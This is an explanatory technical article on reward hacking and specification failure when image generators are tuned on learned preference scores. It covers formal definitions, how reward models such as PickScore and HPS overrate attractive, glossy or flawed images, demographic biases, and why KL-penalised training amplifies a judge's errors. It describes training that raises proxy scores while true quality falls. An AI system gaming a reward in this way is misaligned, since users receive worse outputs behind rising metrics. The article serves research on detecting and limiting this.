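# Reward hacking and specification failure in preference-tuned image generators

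## What does it mean for an image generator to game its reward?

A text-to-image model, or generator, produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Users of OpenAI's tools alone create four billion images a week, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). After a generator's initial training, developers usually train it further to score well on an automatic measure of beauty, human preference or agreement with the prompt. These measures are imperfect, and reward hacking occurs when training exploits their errors, so that the score rises while the pictures get worse.

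### From noise to picture

The dominant design is the diffusion model, which the tutorial *Diffusion Models* (2025) summarizes as turning noise into data. During training, a fixed process gradually adds random noise to images, and a neural network learns to remove it. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise, and the network removes the noise step by step.

Many recent generators use a variant, flow matching. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, write one step of it as

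$$x_{i+1} = x_i + (t_{i+1} - t_i)\, v_\theta(x_i; t_i, c)$$

Here $x_i$ is the picture after $i$ steps, $t$ is the noise level, which runs from 1 (pure noise) down to 0 (the finished image), and $c$ is a numerical encoding of the prompt. The network's output $v_\theta$ is the direction in which to change the whole picture. Each step moves the picture towards the average of the clean images that fit both the prompt and the current noisy picture. Broad layout emerges first and fine detail last. McAllister and colleagues use 40 steps in their training runs.

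The same prompt gives a different picture for each patch of starting noise, which the user can fix with a "seed" number. So a generator with a prompt defines a probability distribution over images. Some images come up often, some rarely and some almost never, and all later training shifts those odds.

An image generator learns to link words to pixels from its training data, a huge collection of captioned images. It learns what "giraffe" looks like because the word often appears in the captions of giraffe pictures. It learns "four" only if captions mention the number, so a picture of four giraffes captioned "giraffes on the savannah" doesn't help it learn to count.

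### Why developers tune a model that can already draw

McAllister and colleagues describe this first round of training, called pre-training, as putting as much knowledge of the world as possible into the model, using loosely curated data and with little concern for the quality of individual images or prompts. The resulting model can draw both beautiful and ugly pictures. A second, much shorter round then makes the beautiful ones more likely. *Lens* (2026), which documents the training of one such generator, gives better quality and reliability as the reason for this second round.

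Developers want images with nicer composition and more expressive light, but nobody can write these qualities as a formula for a computer to optimise. Instead, developers optimise a proxy reward, a substitute measure that a program can compute for any image. This reward often comes from a reward model, a network that scores images, usually after learning from people's choices between pairs of images. Preference tuning is training a generator on such choices or on a model that predicts them.

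Many reward models descend from CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors (long lists of numbers) so that an image and a fitting text end up close together. The simplest score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is higher when they point in more similar directions. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) lists this score among the common judges. Other judges are vision-language models, which are language models that take images as well as text. These can answer a question such as "Are there four giraffes?", and the training program converts the answer into a number.

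In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) raised the open-weight generator FLUX.2-dev by 69 points on a public leaderboard where people vote blind between two images. On the usual Elo scale, the tuned version would win about six in ten comparisons against the untuned one. This gain required a mix of several rewards with safeguards. When the same team trained FLUX.2-dev on a preference score alone, the score kept rising while the real quality levelled off and then fell. Even a more careful version of the recipe left recurring faults. For example, the tuned generator covered a napkin in garbled lettering when the prompt specified no text, and produced something close to a photograph when the prompt was for a storybook illustration.

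The usual restraint makes use of the generator as it was before tuning, the reference model. A KL penalty charges the generator for moving away from it. In the notation of He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a method for restraining this kind of training, the goal becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\tilde R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

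The first term is the average proxy reward of the images. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the tuned generator is exactly as likely as the reference model to produce any given image, and it grows as the tuned generator produces more images that the reference model would rarely produce. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised.

### A formal definition

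The reference model also supplies the yardstick for saying when a reward has gone wrong. Write $\tilde R$ for the proxy reward, $R$ for the true reward (what people actually want), and $J(\pi, R)$ for the average of $R$ over the images that a generator $\pi$ produces. He and colleagues call $\tilde R$ hackable if

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}, R) \quad \text{for some } \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \tilde R)$$

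A proxy reward is hackable if a generator that maximizes it produces images with a lower average true reward than those of the untouched reference model. Real training never quite reaches that maximum, so in practice, reward hacking means that a generator trained on the proxy has ended up below the reference model on the true reward.

The definition comes from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), which adds a condition that He and colleagues leave out. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the starting model's behaviour. Without this condition, someone could reward the exact opposite of what they want and call the bad results hacking. In the paper's traffic example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes among ordinary drivers, so speed looks like a sensible reward for a fleet of self-driving cars in a simulator. When optimised for speed, the cars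 learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved quickly but drivers on the ramps never finished their commutes. The correlation between speed and shorter commutes held only for the kind of driving people normally do.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) had earlier set a far stricter standard, under which a proxy is safe only if improving it can never make the true reward worse. The paper proves that when every randomised policy is allowed, no proxy meets this standard except in trivial cases, such as a constant reward or one that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Every usable image judge is therefore hackable by this standard, so it does little to help anyone choose between judges. A comparison with the reference model at least separates bad outcomes from tolerable ones.

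This definition also counts a generator as hacked only if it ends up worse than the original, so a generator can lose much of what it gained in training without qualifying. Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2-dev on preference scores alone and had an AI judge compare the best checkpoint with the original. The checkpoint won 51% of the comparisons with one reward model and 46% with another, which is roughly a draw. They tuned a second generator, Ideogram 4, the same way but with an extra reward for legible text, and it won only 27% and 33%. If the judge's verdicts stand in for the true reward, Ideogram 4 is a clear case of reward hacking, while FLUX.2-dev at its best checkpoint is borderline, even though its quality also fell later in training.

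Nobody can measure $R$ directly, so researchers use human votes or held-out scores from judges that played no part in the training, and the verdict can depend on which they pick. He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, without a KL penalty, on GenEval, a test in which an object detector checks pictures for the right objects, numbers, positions and colours. The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, but HPSv3, a held-out preference score, fell from 9.70 to 6.73. Whether the model improved therefore depends on whether a user needs only the right number of objects or also wants a decent picture.

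### Four giraffes, three possible faults

A tuned generator can produce a bad picture without reward hacking. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a model that inspects its own drafts working on the GenEval prompt "four giraffes". The model writes three times that the picture has three giraffes, and each time it adds an instruction to draw one more. What went wrong in a picture like that?

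The generator may be unable to draw four giraffes, or may manage it too rarely to matter. This is a capability failure, and the clearest evidence of it comes from larger numbers. He and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew ten objects correctly about 1% of the time. This inability is a matter of degree, though. After training on prompts with one to nine objects, their version drew ten correctly 38% of the time and eleven 18%. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) tested prompts asking for ten to thirty objects. One base model drew the exact number in 5.7% of images. A version trained with rewards for counts of two to seven reached 11.2%, but most of its successes were at ten and eleven, and from twelve upwards it was right in only 3.5% of images.

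Or the training target may leave the number out, which is a specification failure. A purely aesthetic score ignores the prompt, so three attractive giraffes score as well as four. Reward models that do take the prompt into account can be nearly as insensitive to the number. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) ran popular reward models through a counting test on which guessing gives 50%. PickScore got 52.8%, ImageReward 55.6% and HPSv3 62.7%. On a second counting test they got 73.8%, 63.4% and 87.2%, so the size of the problem depends a good deal on the test. But where a reward model does no better than chance, tuning doesn't push the generator to draw the fourth giraffe, and the error remains.

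Reward hacking happens when training leads a generator to produce pictures that its reward function scores too highly. Suppose the reward comes from a detector that counts giraffes. A picture of four heads on two tangled bodies might earn full marks, and tuning would then make such pictures common. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao et al., 2026) paired clean images with visibly broken ones for the same prompts. For "a photo of a bird above a scissors", the preference model HPS scored the clean picture 0.2795 and the broken one 0.2988, while an object detector gave both full marks.

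The last two faults overlap. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call a reward misspecified whenever it fails to rank outputs as the true objective would. They reserve "reward hacking" for optimisation that systematically moves a model towards outputs with a high proxy reward but a lower true reward. Every hack therefore exploits a specification failure, though many such failures go unexploited.

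A practical way to tell the faults apart is to compare the judge's scores for the wrong image and a correct image for the same prompt. If the wrong image scores lower, the judge is penalizing the error and the generator is the bottleneck, so a stronger base model or more training may help. If the two images score about the same, the target doesn't penalize the error, and more training on it will fix the error only by luck. If the wrong image scores higher, more training will probably make things worse. Before calling this hacking, it is still necessary to check whether the error has become more common since the reference model, because a judge can overrate a kind of picture that the generator never learns to produce.

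In Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs, HPS scored the clean image higher in 108, barely better than chance, and often scored the flawed image higher. For the same kind of error, the detector tied on 143 pairs, as expected of a tool that detects objects but doesn't measure whether they are intact.

When researchers have no correct image for comparison, they can use a held-out score instead. He et al. show samples from their own training runs that received high proxy rewards but very low scores from other judges. Some faults do not show in a single image. Ban et al. found it hard to tell from one image whether a cartoon had become too photographic, so they compared it with the reference model's image for the same prompt.

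### Why images are a hard case

Anyone can see that the giraffe pictures are wrong, but most of what people want from an image has no such check. He et al. contrast this with language models, whose developers can often reward a correct mathematical answer or a program that compiles. For images, rules can cover a few things, such as the spelling of a shop sign or the number of objects a detector finds. For everything else, developers rely on models of human taste, which are reliable only for images like the ones they learned from. People also often disagree about taste, which makes it hard to learn reliably. In the aesthetic comparisons in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators agreed unanimously on 42.4% of pairs. When they rated images one at a time on a five-point scale, all five gave the same rating to only 5.7% of images.

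A prompt also has many acceptable images. Ban and colleagues use the example of a country road in an Impressionist style. Adding a woman or some flowers is a fair artistic choice there, but would be a mistake if the prompt spelled out exactly what should appear. A reward that penalizes every addition discourages such artistic choices, while one that tolerates additions lets the gibberish on the napkin through. To address this, they had a language model classify prompts as strict, neutral or open. Two of the researchers then labelled 400 prompts blind, and their labels matched the model's 77.8% of the time, so even how literally to take a prompt is partly a matter of opinion.

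McAllister and colleagues point out that the pre-training objective has a single best solution, fixed by the training images, so it keeps correcting every aspect of the picture. A reward for legible text, for example, doesn't constrain colour or composition, so these can drift during tuning even if no judge favours the change.

Sameness is even harder to catch, because the formal definition does not cover it. $J(\pi, R)$ is an average over single images, and an image's reward does not depend on whether other images look like it. A generator could therefore answer every request for an Impressionist country road with the same excellent painting without lowering its average true reward. Tuning does reduce variety in practice, a problem known as diversity collapse. In He and colleagues' GenEval run, a measure of how much images for the same prompt differ fell from 21.84 to 15.6.

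## What do the reward models actually measure?

A reward model that scores one image at a time can't detect a lack of variety across images. The other faults it misses depend on its inputs and on the human judgments it was trained on. One common reward model, an aesthetic predictor, doesn't receive the prompt, so it can't measure whether the image matches it.

### A beauty score and a caption score

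LAION, a non-profit organisation that publishes training data for image models, built its aesthetic predictor to sort web images by visual appeal. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes a model that predicts people's answers to "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" The second version learned from 176,000 ratings of AI-generated images, 15,000 rated logos and 250,000 photographs from the competition site dpchallenge.com. It multiplies each number in CLIP's vector for the image by a fixed weight and adds up the results, without using the prompt. Schuhmann's team also tried larger networks, some of which predicted the ratings slightly more accurately, but kept the simple version because the images it ranked highest looked best to them.

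The predictor influenced generators before anyone tuned them. LAION used it to select 600 million images with a predicted score of 5 or more, and the developers of the first Stable Diffusion model trained on this set. Tuning that model on the same score reinforces the bias towards high-scoring images already present in its training data.

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) audited the predictor on several collections, including 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. The predictor scored images of women systematically higher than images of men and of LGBTQ+ people, according to a summary in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026).

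CLIPScore does use the text. *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced it as a way to grade captions for a given picture without a human-written caption for comparison. With $c$ for CLIP's vector of the caption and $v$ for its vector of the image, *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the formula as

$$\mathrm{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

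A cosine of 0.30 gives a score of 0.75, and any negative cosine gives zero. Developers of image generators reverse the test by holding the text fixed and comparing pictures. But CLIP compresses the whole prompt into a single vector, and it is weak on word order and on which attribute belongs to which object. It also wasn't trained on people's preferences. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) tested an unmodified CLIP model on two sets of human choices between images. The model's choices matched people's 57.1% of the time on one set and 65.1% on the other, where guessing gives 50%.

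### Turning choices into scores

Later judges learned from comparisons. The standard way to turn a pile of choices into a score is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each image a number $r$, and the gap between two images' numbers sets the probability that a person will choose one over the other:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Mannering and colleagues show two generated faces. The first, from Stable Diffusion v1.5 (2022), is attractive but has visible flaws. The second, from GPT-Image-2 (2026), has the same structure but is unattractive. PickScore gave the first face 20.52 and the second 20.03. The gap is 0.49, and $\sigma(0.49)$ is about 0.62, so PickScore predicts that people would choose the flawed but attractive face 62% of the time. ImageReward gave the two faces 0.79 and 0.51, which corresponds to 57%.

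During training, the loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose the attractive face, PickScore's loss would be $-\ln 0.62 \approx 0.48$. If the annotator chose the other face, the loss would be $-\ln 0.38 \approx 0.97$, and training would adjust the network more strongly toward that choice.

This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both leaves the prediction unchanged, so a score of 20.52 doesn't by itself mean that a picture is good. When an annotator has to choose between two bad images, training raises the score of the less bad one just as it would raise a good image's score.

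### Whose choices?

For *ImageReward* (2023), Xu, Liu and colleagues recruited annotators through a professional annotation company. The annotators reviewed 8,878 prompts by real users, each with four to nine images. They rated every image on seven-point scales for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and overall quality, and ticked boxes for particular faults, reporting malformed bodies in 21% of images. They then ranked the images for each prompt from best to worst, which produced 136,892 pairs. They had written guidance for some common conflicts, including a rule that a harmless image should rank above a toxic one even if the toxic one fits the prompt better. The reward model extends BLIP, a model that relates images to text, and combines features of the image and the prompt to output a single number.

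For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app where anyone could type a prompt and receive two images. The user clicked one or declared a tie, and the app replaced the rejected image with a new one. Mannering and colleagues quote the instruction as "Click the image you personally prefer." Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore, an adapted CLIP model, on 583,747 of these comparisons from 4,375 users.

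These users knew what they wanted when they wrote the prompt, whereas a hired annotator has to guess. But nobody told them how to weigh beauty against accuracy, and the dataset records only which image they picked. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that the images PickScore ranked highest were often prettier than those plain CLIP ranked highest, though sometimes less faithful to the prompt.

HPSv2 is also an adapted CLIP model. Wu and colleagues hired 50 people to rank images and 7 to check the work, and collected 798,090 choices in a dataset called HPD v2. Their guidelines asked for rankings by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal" and told annotators to consider image quality and alignment with the prompt. According to *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), image quality took precedence. If a prompt asked for four giraffes, an annotator who ranked a beautiful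 image of three above a badly blurred image of four was following the instructions, so the specification failure began before the reward model was trained.

The newer HPSv3 was trained on real photographs as well as generated images. *HPSv3* (2025) reports that the model predicted 76.9% of human choices on its own test set, an accuracy 19.3% higher than HPSv2's.

People often disagree about which image is better, which limits how high such a figure could go. Two of ImageReward's annotators chose the same image in 65.3% of pairs, and two of HPD v2's did so in 78.1%. The table compares these rates with the judges' accuracy in tests by Kirstain and colleagues (first column) and Wu and colleagues (the other two). Guessing gives 56.8% on Pick-a-Pic because its scoring rule gives half a point for some ties.

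| Human choices predicted (%) | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward | HPD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 56.8 | 50 | 50 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 56.8 | 57.4 | 76.8 |
| CLIP | 60.8 | 57.1 | 65.1 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 | 65.1 | 74.0 |
| PickScore | 70.5 | 62.9 | 79.8 |
| HPSv2 | – | 65.7 | 83.3 |
| Another person | 68.0 | 65.3 | 78.1 |

PickScore and HPSv2 each predict people's image preferences on their own datasets more accurately than another person does. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that learns from many people can predict the typical choice better than one person with their own tastes. In the Pick-a-Pic test, the human experts also didn't know what the original user had in mind.

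The aesthetic predictor never receives the prompt, yet on HPD v2 it does better than ImageReward and comes within two points of human agreement. Looks alone are enough to predict most of those annotators' choices. On Pick-a-Pic, however, it does no better than guessing. The instructions may explain some of this difference, but so may the images, because HPD v2's test set includes several weak early generators whose pictures most people would reject at a glance.

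Annotators also agree less when the two images are closer in quality. Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed on 93.1% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE, but on only 65.2% of those between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. In preference tuning, the competing images come from the same generator and prompt, so most comparisons are the close ones on which human choices give the least guidance.

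### Beauty and fidelity in one number

Suppose a preference score were the sum of points for beauty and points for fidelity to the prompt, and the prompt asks for four giraffes. Picture A shows three giraffes at sunset and gets 2 for beauty and 0 for fidelity. Picture B shows four giraffes in flat light and gets 0.5 for beauty and 1 for fidelity. The totals are 2 for A and 1.5 for B, so by the Bradley–Terry formula people would choose A 62% of the time.

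In another pair, picture C gets 0.5 for beauty and 1.5 for fidelity, while picture D gets 1 and 0.5. The totals are again 2 and 1.5, and the prediction is again 62%. Beauty decided the first comparison and fidelity decided this one, but the total scores and the annotator's label are the same in both. Real reward models combine beauty and fidelity in more complicated ways, and the two are no easier to separate afterwards.

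A generator in training receives only the reward model's total score. If better lighting is easier to learn than drawing the fourth giraffe a prompt asks for, training will improve the lighting.

Xu and colleagues' annotators rated alignment and fidelity separately, so the data could have kept the two apart, but ImageReward's training formula uses only the final ranking. The fidelity ratings also mixed several qualities, since the definition covered whether objects looked realistic, were free of errors and were aesthetically pleasing.

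### Detectors and yes-or-no questions

An object detector avoids this mixture because it doesn't judge beauty. It draws labelled boxes around the objects it recognises, and a program compares their labels, numbers and positions with the prompt. GenEval works this way, as do two earlier tests, DALL-Eval and VISOR, which Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*. The method suits "four giraffes" but cannot assess "a melancholy giraffe in the style of a woodcut", because a detector can't draw a box around melancholy. It also passes malformed objects that are still recognisable, as with Hong and colleagues' mangled images, which earned full marks.

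VQAScore covers more of the prompt by including all of it in a question to a vision-language model. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) words the question as "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability that the model assigns to the answer "Yes".

VQAScore works for any sentence, including ones about style or action. But a prompt with ten requirements still gets one number, which doesn't show which requirement failed, and if the vision-language model miscounts the giraffes in an image, the score will be wrong too. Still, *GenAI-Bench* (2024) reports that choosing the image with the highest VQAScore from nine candidates raised human ratings of prompt match. Choosing among nine ordinary images exploits the score's errors far less than training does.

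Other vision-language judges learn to evaluate images directly. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) presents UnifiedReward, a single judge for images and video that evaluates both generated pictures and answers to questions about pictures. In a successor, *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), the judge writes a step-by-step assessment along several dimensions before giving its verdict. In principle, a developer could use this assessment to see whether beauty or fidelity decided the verdict. But the same work found that the training also made the judge more accurate when it skipped the written steps, so the assessment may not fully explain the score.

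### An early test of prompt matching

Accuracy on preference data doesn't show whether a judge can tell if an image matches its prompt. To test this, Kim and colleagues built the Text-Image Alignment Assessment (TIA2) benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. It contains 27,500 images generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1, fifty for each of 550 prompts. Of the prompts, 150 ask for one to six of an object, 300 ask for two different objects together, and 100 come from existing collections. Three annotators, told to put alignment first, labelled each image as a good or bad match, and the majority label was used.

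The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen good match above a randomly chosen bad match for the same prompt. Guessing gives 0.5. On the counting prompts, CLIP reached 0.595, ImageReward 0.657 and PickScore 0.731. All three did better on the two-object prompts, at 0.717, 0.774 and 0.785. Learning from preferences helped, but even PickScore put a wrong count above a right one about a quarter of the time. Newer judges haven't entirely fixed this, as HPSv3's weak result on one of the 2026 counting tests shows.

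Kim and colleagues' correction, TextNorm, starts from the idea that a picture which really shows two dogs should score well for "two dogs" and badly for "three dogs". It therefore compares the score for the user's prompt $x_0$ with the scores of the same image $y$ for similar but wrong prompts $x_1, \dots, x_m$:

$$r^X(x_0, y) = \frac{e^{r(x_0, y)/\tau}}{e^{r(x_0, y)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{r(x_j, y)/\tau}}$$

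The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a given gap between scores affects the corrected score. Suppose $\tau = 1$ and the prompt is "two dogs". A picture that scores 2.0 for the prompt, 1.9 for "three dogs" and −1 for "three cats" gets a corrected score of 0.51. Another that scores only 1.8 for the prompt, but 0.3 and −1 for the alternatives, gets 0.78. The second picture now ranks higher because the first scored almost as well for "three dogs" as for "two dogs".

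The full method also combines PickScore with ImageReward, which raised the counting result to 0.807. The comparison with wrong prompts accounts for a small part of the improvement. Across the whole benchmark, PickScore alone averaged 0.764, adding the comparison raised the average to 0.780, and adding ImageReward raised it to 0.822. When the alternative prompts were random rather than carefully chosen, the average dropped to 0.641. Kim and colleagues tuned the method's settings on the benchmark, so its results there are probably somewhat inflated.

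Kim and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the corrected score, comparing two training methods. Human evaluators found that images from the stronger method, reinforcement learning, matched the prompts much better but looked worse. Kim and colleagues suspect that their own instructions caused this, because the annotators had judged mainly prompt alignment and the correction was tuned to those judgements.

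### Do the judges underrate detail?

Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025), presented the opposite complaint at the computer-vision conference ICCV. They argue that judges with a CLIP or BLIP base mark down richly detailed images, because a short prompt can't account for everything in them. They split the information in an image $v$ into the part it shares with the text $t$ and the part it adds, $I(v) = I(v;t) + I(v|t)$, and approximate CLIP's score as

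$$\mathrm{CLIP}(v, t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t) \cdot I(v)}}$$

Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information, and the picture shows all 4 and adds 5 more. The score is $4/\sqrt{4 \times 9} \approx 0.67$. If the picture adds 12 units instead, the score falls to $4/\sqrt{4 \times 16} = 0.5$, although the picture still shows everything the user asked for. This is more a suggestive analogy than a derivation, since CLIP measures the angle between vectors, not a quantity of information.

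To test it, they had a language model expand 360,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic and gave the longer versions to recent generators. They then measured how often each reward model scored the new image above the one the original user had preferred. The rate was 52.8% for CLIP, 58.0% for ImageReward, 71.6% for HPSv2 and 75.4% for PickScore. So the problem is serious for plain CLIP and ImageReward, and much milder for HPSv2 and PickScore, the two CLIP models trained on large preference datasets. The aesthetic predictor, which doesn't use the prompt, had the highest rate, at 77.8%.

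These figures are based on the assumption that the detailed image is always better. Ba and colleagues set that ranking by rule and didn't ask anyone to compare the images. Their own new judge, which was trained on the same rule, scored 100%. The detailed images also came from newer generators, so they could be better or worse for other reasons.

The differences are smaller within a single generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. Expanding the prompts lowered the average CLIP score from 0.340 to 0.326 and ImageReward from 0.955 to 0.914, while PickScore barely changed, from 22.03 to 22.01. Some of that drop may be correct. A user who asks for "a field" might enjoy an unrequested waterfall or be annoyed by it, but a lower score for prompt matching is reasonable either way.

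### What the 2026 audits found in faces

Overall preference can also reflect criteria that have little to do with the prompt or image quality. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces, all presented as AI-generated. Half were real photographs, so the researchers could compare two real faces of roughly equal fidelity. Participants tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive, even when the instructions asked about "image fidelity/quality". The effect was stronger when the instructions asked about "aesthetic preference".

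The reward models show the same pattern. Mannering and colleagues edited 100 faces along 40 attributes, such as hair colour or face shape, and scored the 16,000 results with the caption "a photo of a face". Attractiveness correlated more strongly with the score than any other attribute for HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64) and HPSv3 (0.52). For ImageReward the correlation was only 0.30, and it disappeared when a language model wrote a specific caption for each image. Plain CLIP had no bias towards attractiveness, which suggests that the bias comes from the preference data. ImageReward's weaker correlation may reflect its annotation instructions, which put the least emphasis on personal taste, although its different base model could also play a part.

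ReNO is a method that leaves the image generator unchanged and searches for starting noise that yields a higher reward score. Mannering and colleagues applied it to the generator PixArt-α, with HPSv2.1 as the reward model and "a photo of an unattractive face" as the prompt. The average attractiveness of the faces, rated from 0 to 1 by a separate model, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. The HPSv2.1 score also rose, from 0.284 to 0.348, so the reward model was giving higher scores to images that contradicted the prompt.

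Abdel Magid and colleagues used the same search to study race and gender. They started from noise that produced a non-White person for a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor". After optimisation for HPS, a classifier labelled the person as White in 89.2% of these images, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Optimisation for PickScore increased the rate of sexualised images by 19% for women and 7% for men. In sets of matched images, HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest even when the prompt contained a word such as "dishonest", so the bias doesn't depend on a flattering description.

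It is less clear what the judges are responding to. The matched images also differ in details such as earrings and background, and the race classifier is itself built on CLIP. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) objects that earlier audits did not separate the effect of an attribute from other changes in the picture, and explains the judges' behaviour as a preference for fidelity. Mannering and colleagues' results on real photographs count somewhat against that explanation, at least for attractiveness. HPSv3's scores still correlated at 0.35 with attractiveness on two sets of real faces. Editing flaws can't be the cause there, though lighting and make-up could be.

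A simple correction can reduce a known bias. Mannering and colleagues adjusted each score for the face's predicted attractiveness, which cut the correlation for HPSv3 from 0.33 to 0.09 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 images. Unknown biases are harder to detect, and comparing reward models may not reveal them, because the LAION predictor, PickScore and HPSv2 are all built on CLIP.

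## How does training turn a reward's errors into the generator's habits?

Tuning changes how often a generator draws each kind of picture. If a reward model overrates glossy pictures, the tuned generator draws more of them, and more of whatever tends to accompany gloss in its output. For training with a KL penalty, a short formula gives where ideal training would end up, and it explains much of what goes wrong.

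### The distribution that tuning aims for

Let $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)$ be the probability that the reference model draws image $x$ for prompt $c$, let $r(x,c)$ be the reward, and let $\beta$ be the weight of the KL penalty. Of all possible generators, the one with the highest average reward after the penalty is

$$p^*(x|c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,c)}{\beta}\right)$$

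The formula multiplies each picture's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and $Z(c)$ rescales the results to sum to one. For any generator $p$, the average reward minus the penalty equals $\beta \log Z(c) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*)$. The first term is the same for every generator, and the divergence in the second term reaches its minimum of zero only when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the optimum.

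In an invented example, the reference model draws four kinds of picture for a prompt. The reward is 1 for a pretty picture and 0 for a plain one, whether or not the picture matches the prompt.

| Kind of picture | Reward | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and pretty | 1 | 5% | 8.1% | 10.4% | 12.5% |
| Faithful and plain | 0 | 25% | 14.8% | 7.0% | 0% |
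| Unfaithful and pretty | 1 | 35% | 56.4% | 72.7% | 87.5% |
| Unfaithful and plain | 0 | 35% | 20.7% | 9.8% | 0% |
| **All faithful pictures** | | **30%** | **22.9%** | **17.4%** | **12.5%** |

The average reward climbs from 0.40 to 1 while the faithful share falls by more than half, even though the reward never penalises a faithful picture. The share falls because only one in eight of the reference model's pretty pictures is faithful, compared with five in twelve of its plain ones. Training multiplies the probability of every pretty picture by the same factor, so the proportion of pretty pictures that are faithful does not change. If the reward also gave one point for faithfulness, the faithful share would rise to 44.6% at $\beta = 1$.

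Fidelity falls from the start in this example, whereas Ban and colleagues' tuning runs on FLUX.2-dev improved real quality before they damaged it. A general rule covers both cases. As the penalty weakens, the average of any quality $q$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[q]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}_{p^*}(q, r)$$

Quality rises as long as the higher-scoring pictures among those the generator produces at that point in training also tend to be better. Laidlaw and colleagues require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the starting model, but this guarantees only that the first small training step helps.

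In a second invented example, the judge overrates one rare kind of picture. The reference model draws 60% dull pictures, 39% good ones and 1% glossy but badly flawed ones. The judge scores them 0, 1 and 2, while people would score them 0, 1 and −1. People's average score is 0.38 for the reference model. As $\beta$ decreases, it rises to 0.57 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.58 at $\beta = 0.5$, then drops to 0.30 at $\beta = 1/3$ and −0.16 at $\beta = 1/4$, where the flawed pictures make up 58% of the output. Measuring the judge's accuracy on the reference model's pictures would barely have revealed the problem, because only 1% of them are flawed in this way.

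With a finely graded score, two pictures rarely tie, so as $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring picture for each prompt. Researchers disagree about what causes this collapse. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, blamed deficiencies in the rewards. They tried randomly switching off up to 95% of the aesthetic predictor during training, but the generator still collapsed to near-identical images. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that maximising expected reward itself causes collapse, and that switching off parts of the predictor creates another reward with its own maximum. The later paper has the better argument about collapse, because even a reward that scored individual images perfectly would give some image the top score,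 though errors in the reward still determine whether that image is any good.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

Nobody can compute $p^*$ directly, because calculating $Z(c)$ requires the reward of every possible image. Developers approximate $p^*$ by generating images, scoring them and adjusting the network.

One early method, reward-weighted regression, applies the formula almost literally. It generates a batch, gives each picture a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, and retrains the generator on the weighted batch. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) point out in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* that this weighting follows the formula only loosely, because the formula concerns the probability of a finished picture, while ordinary diffusion training works with only a bound on that probability.

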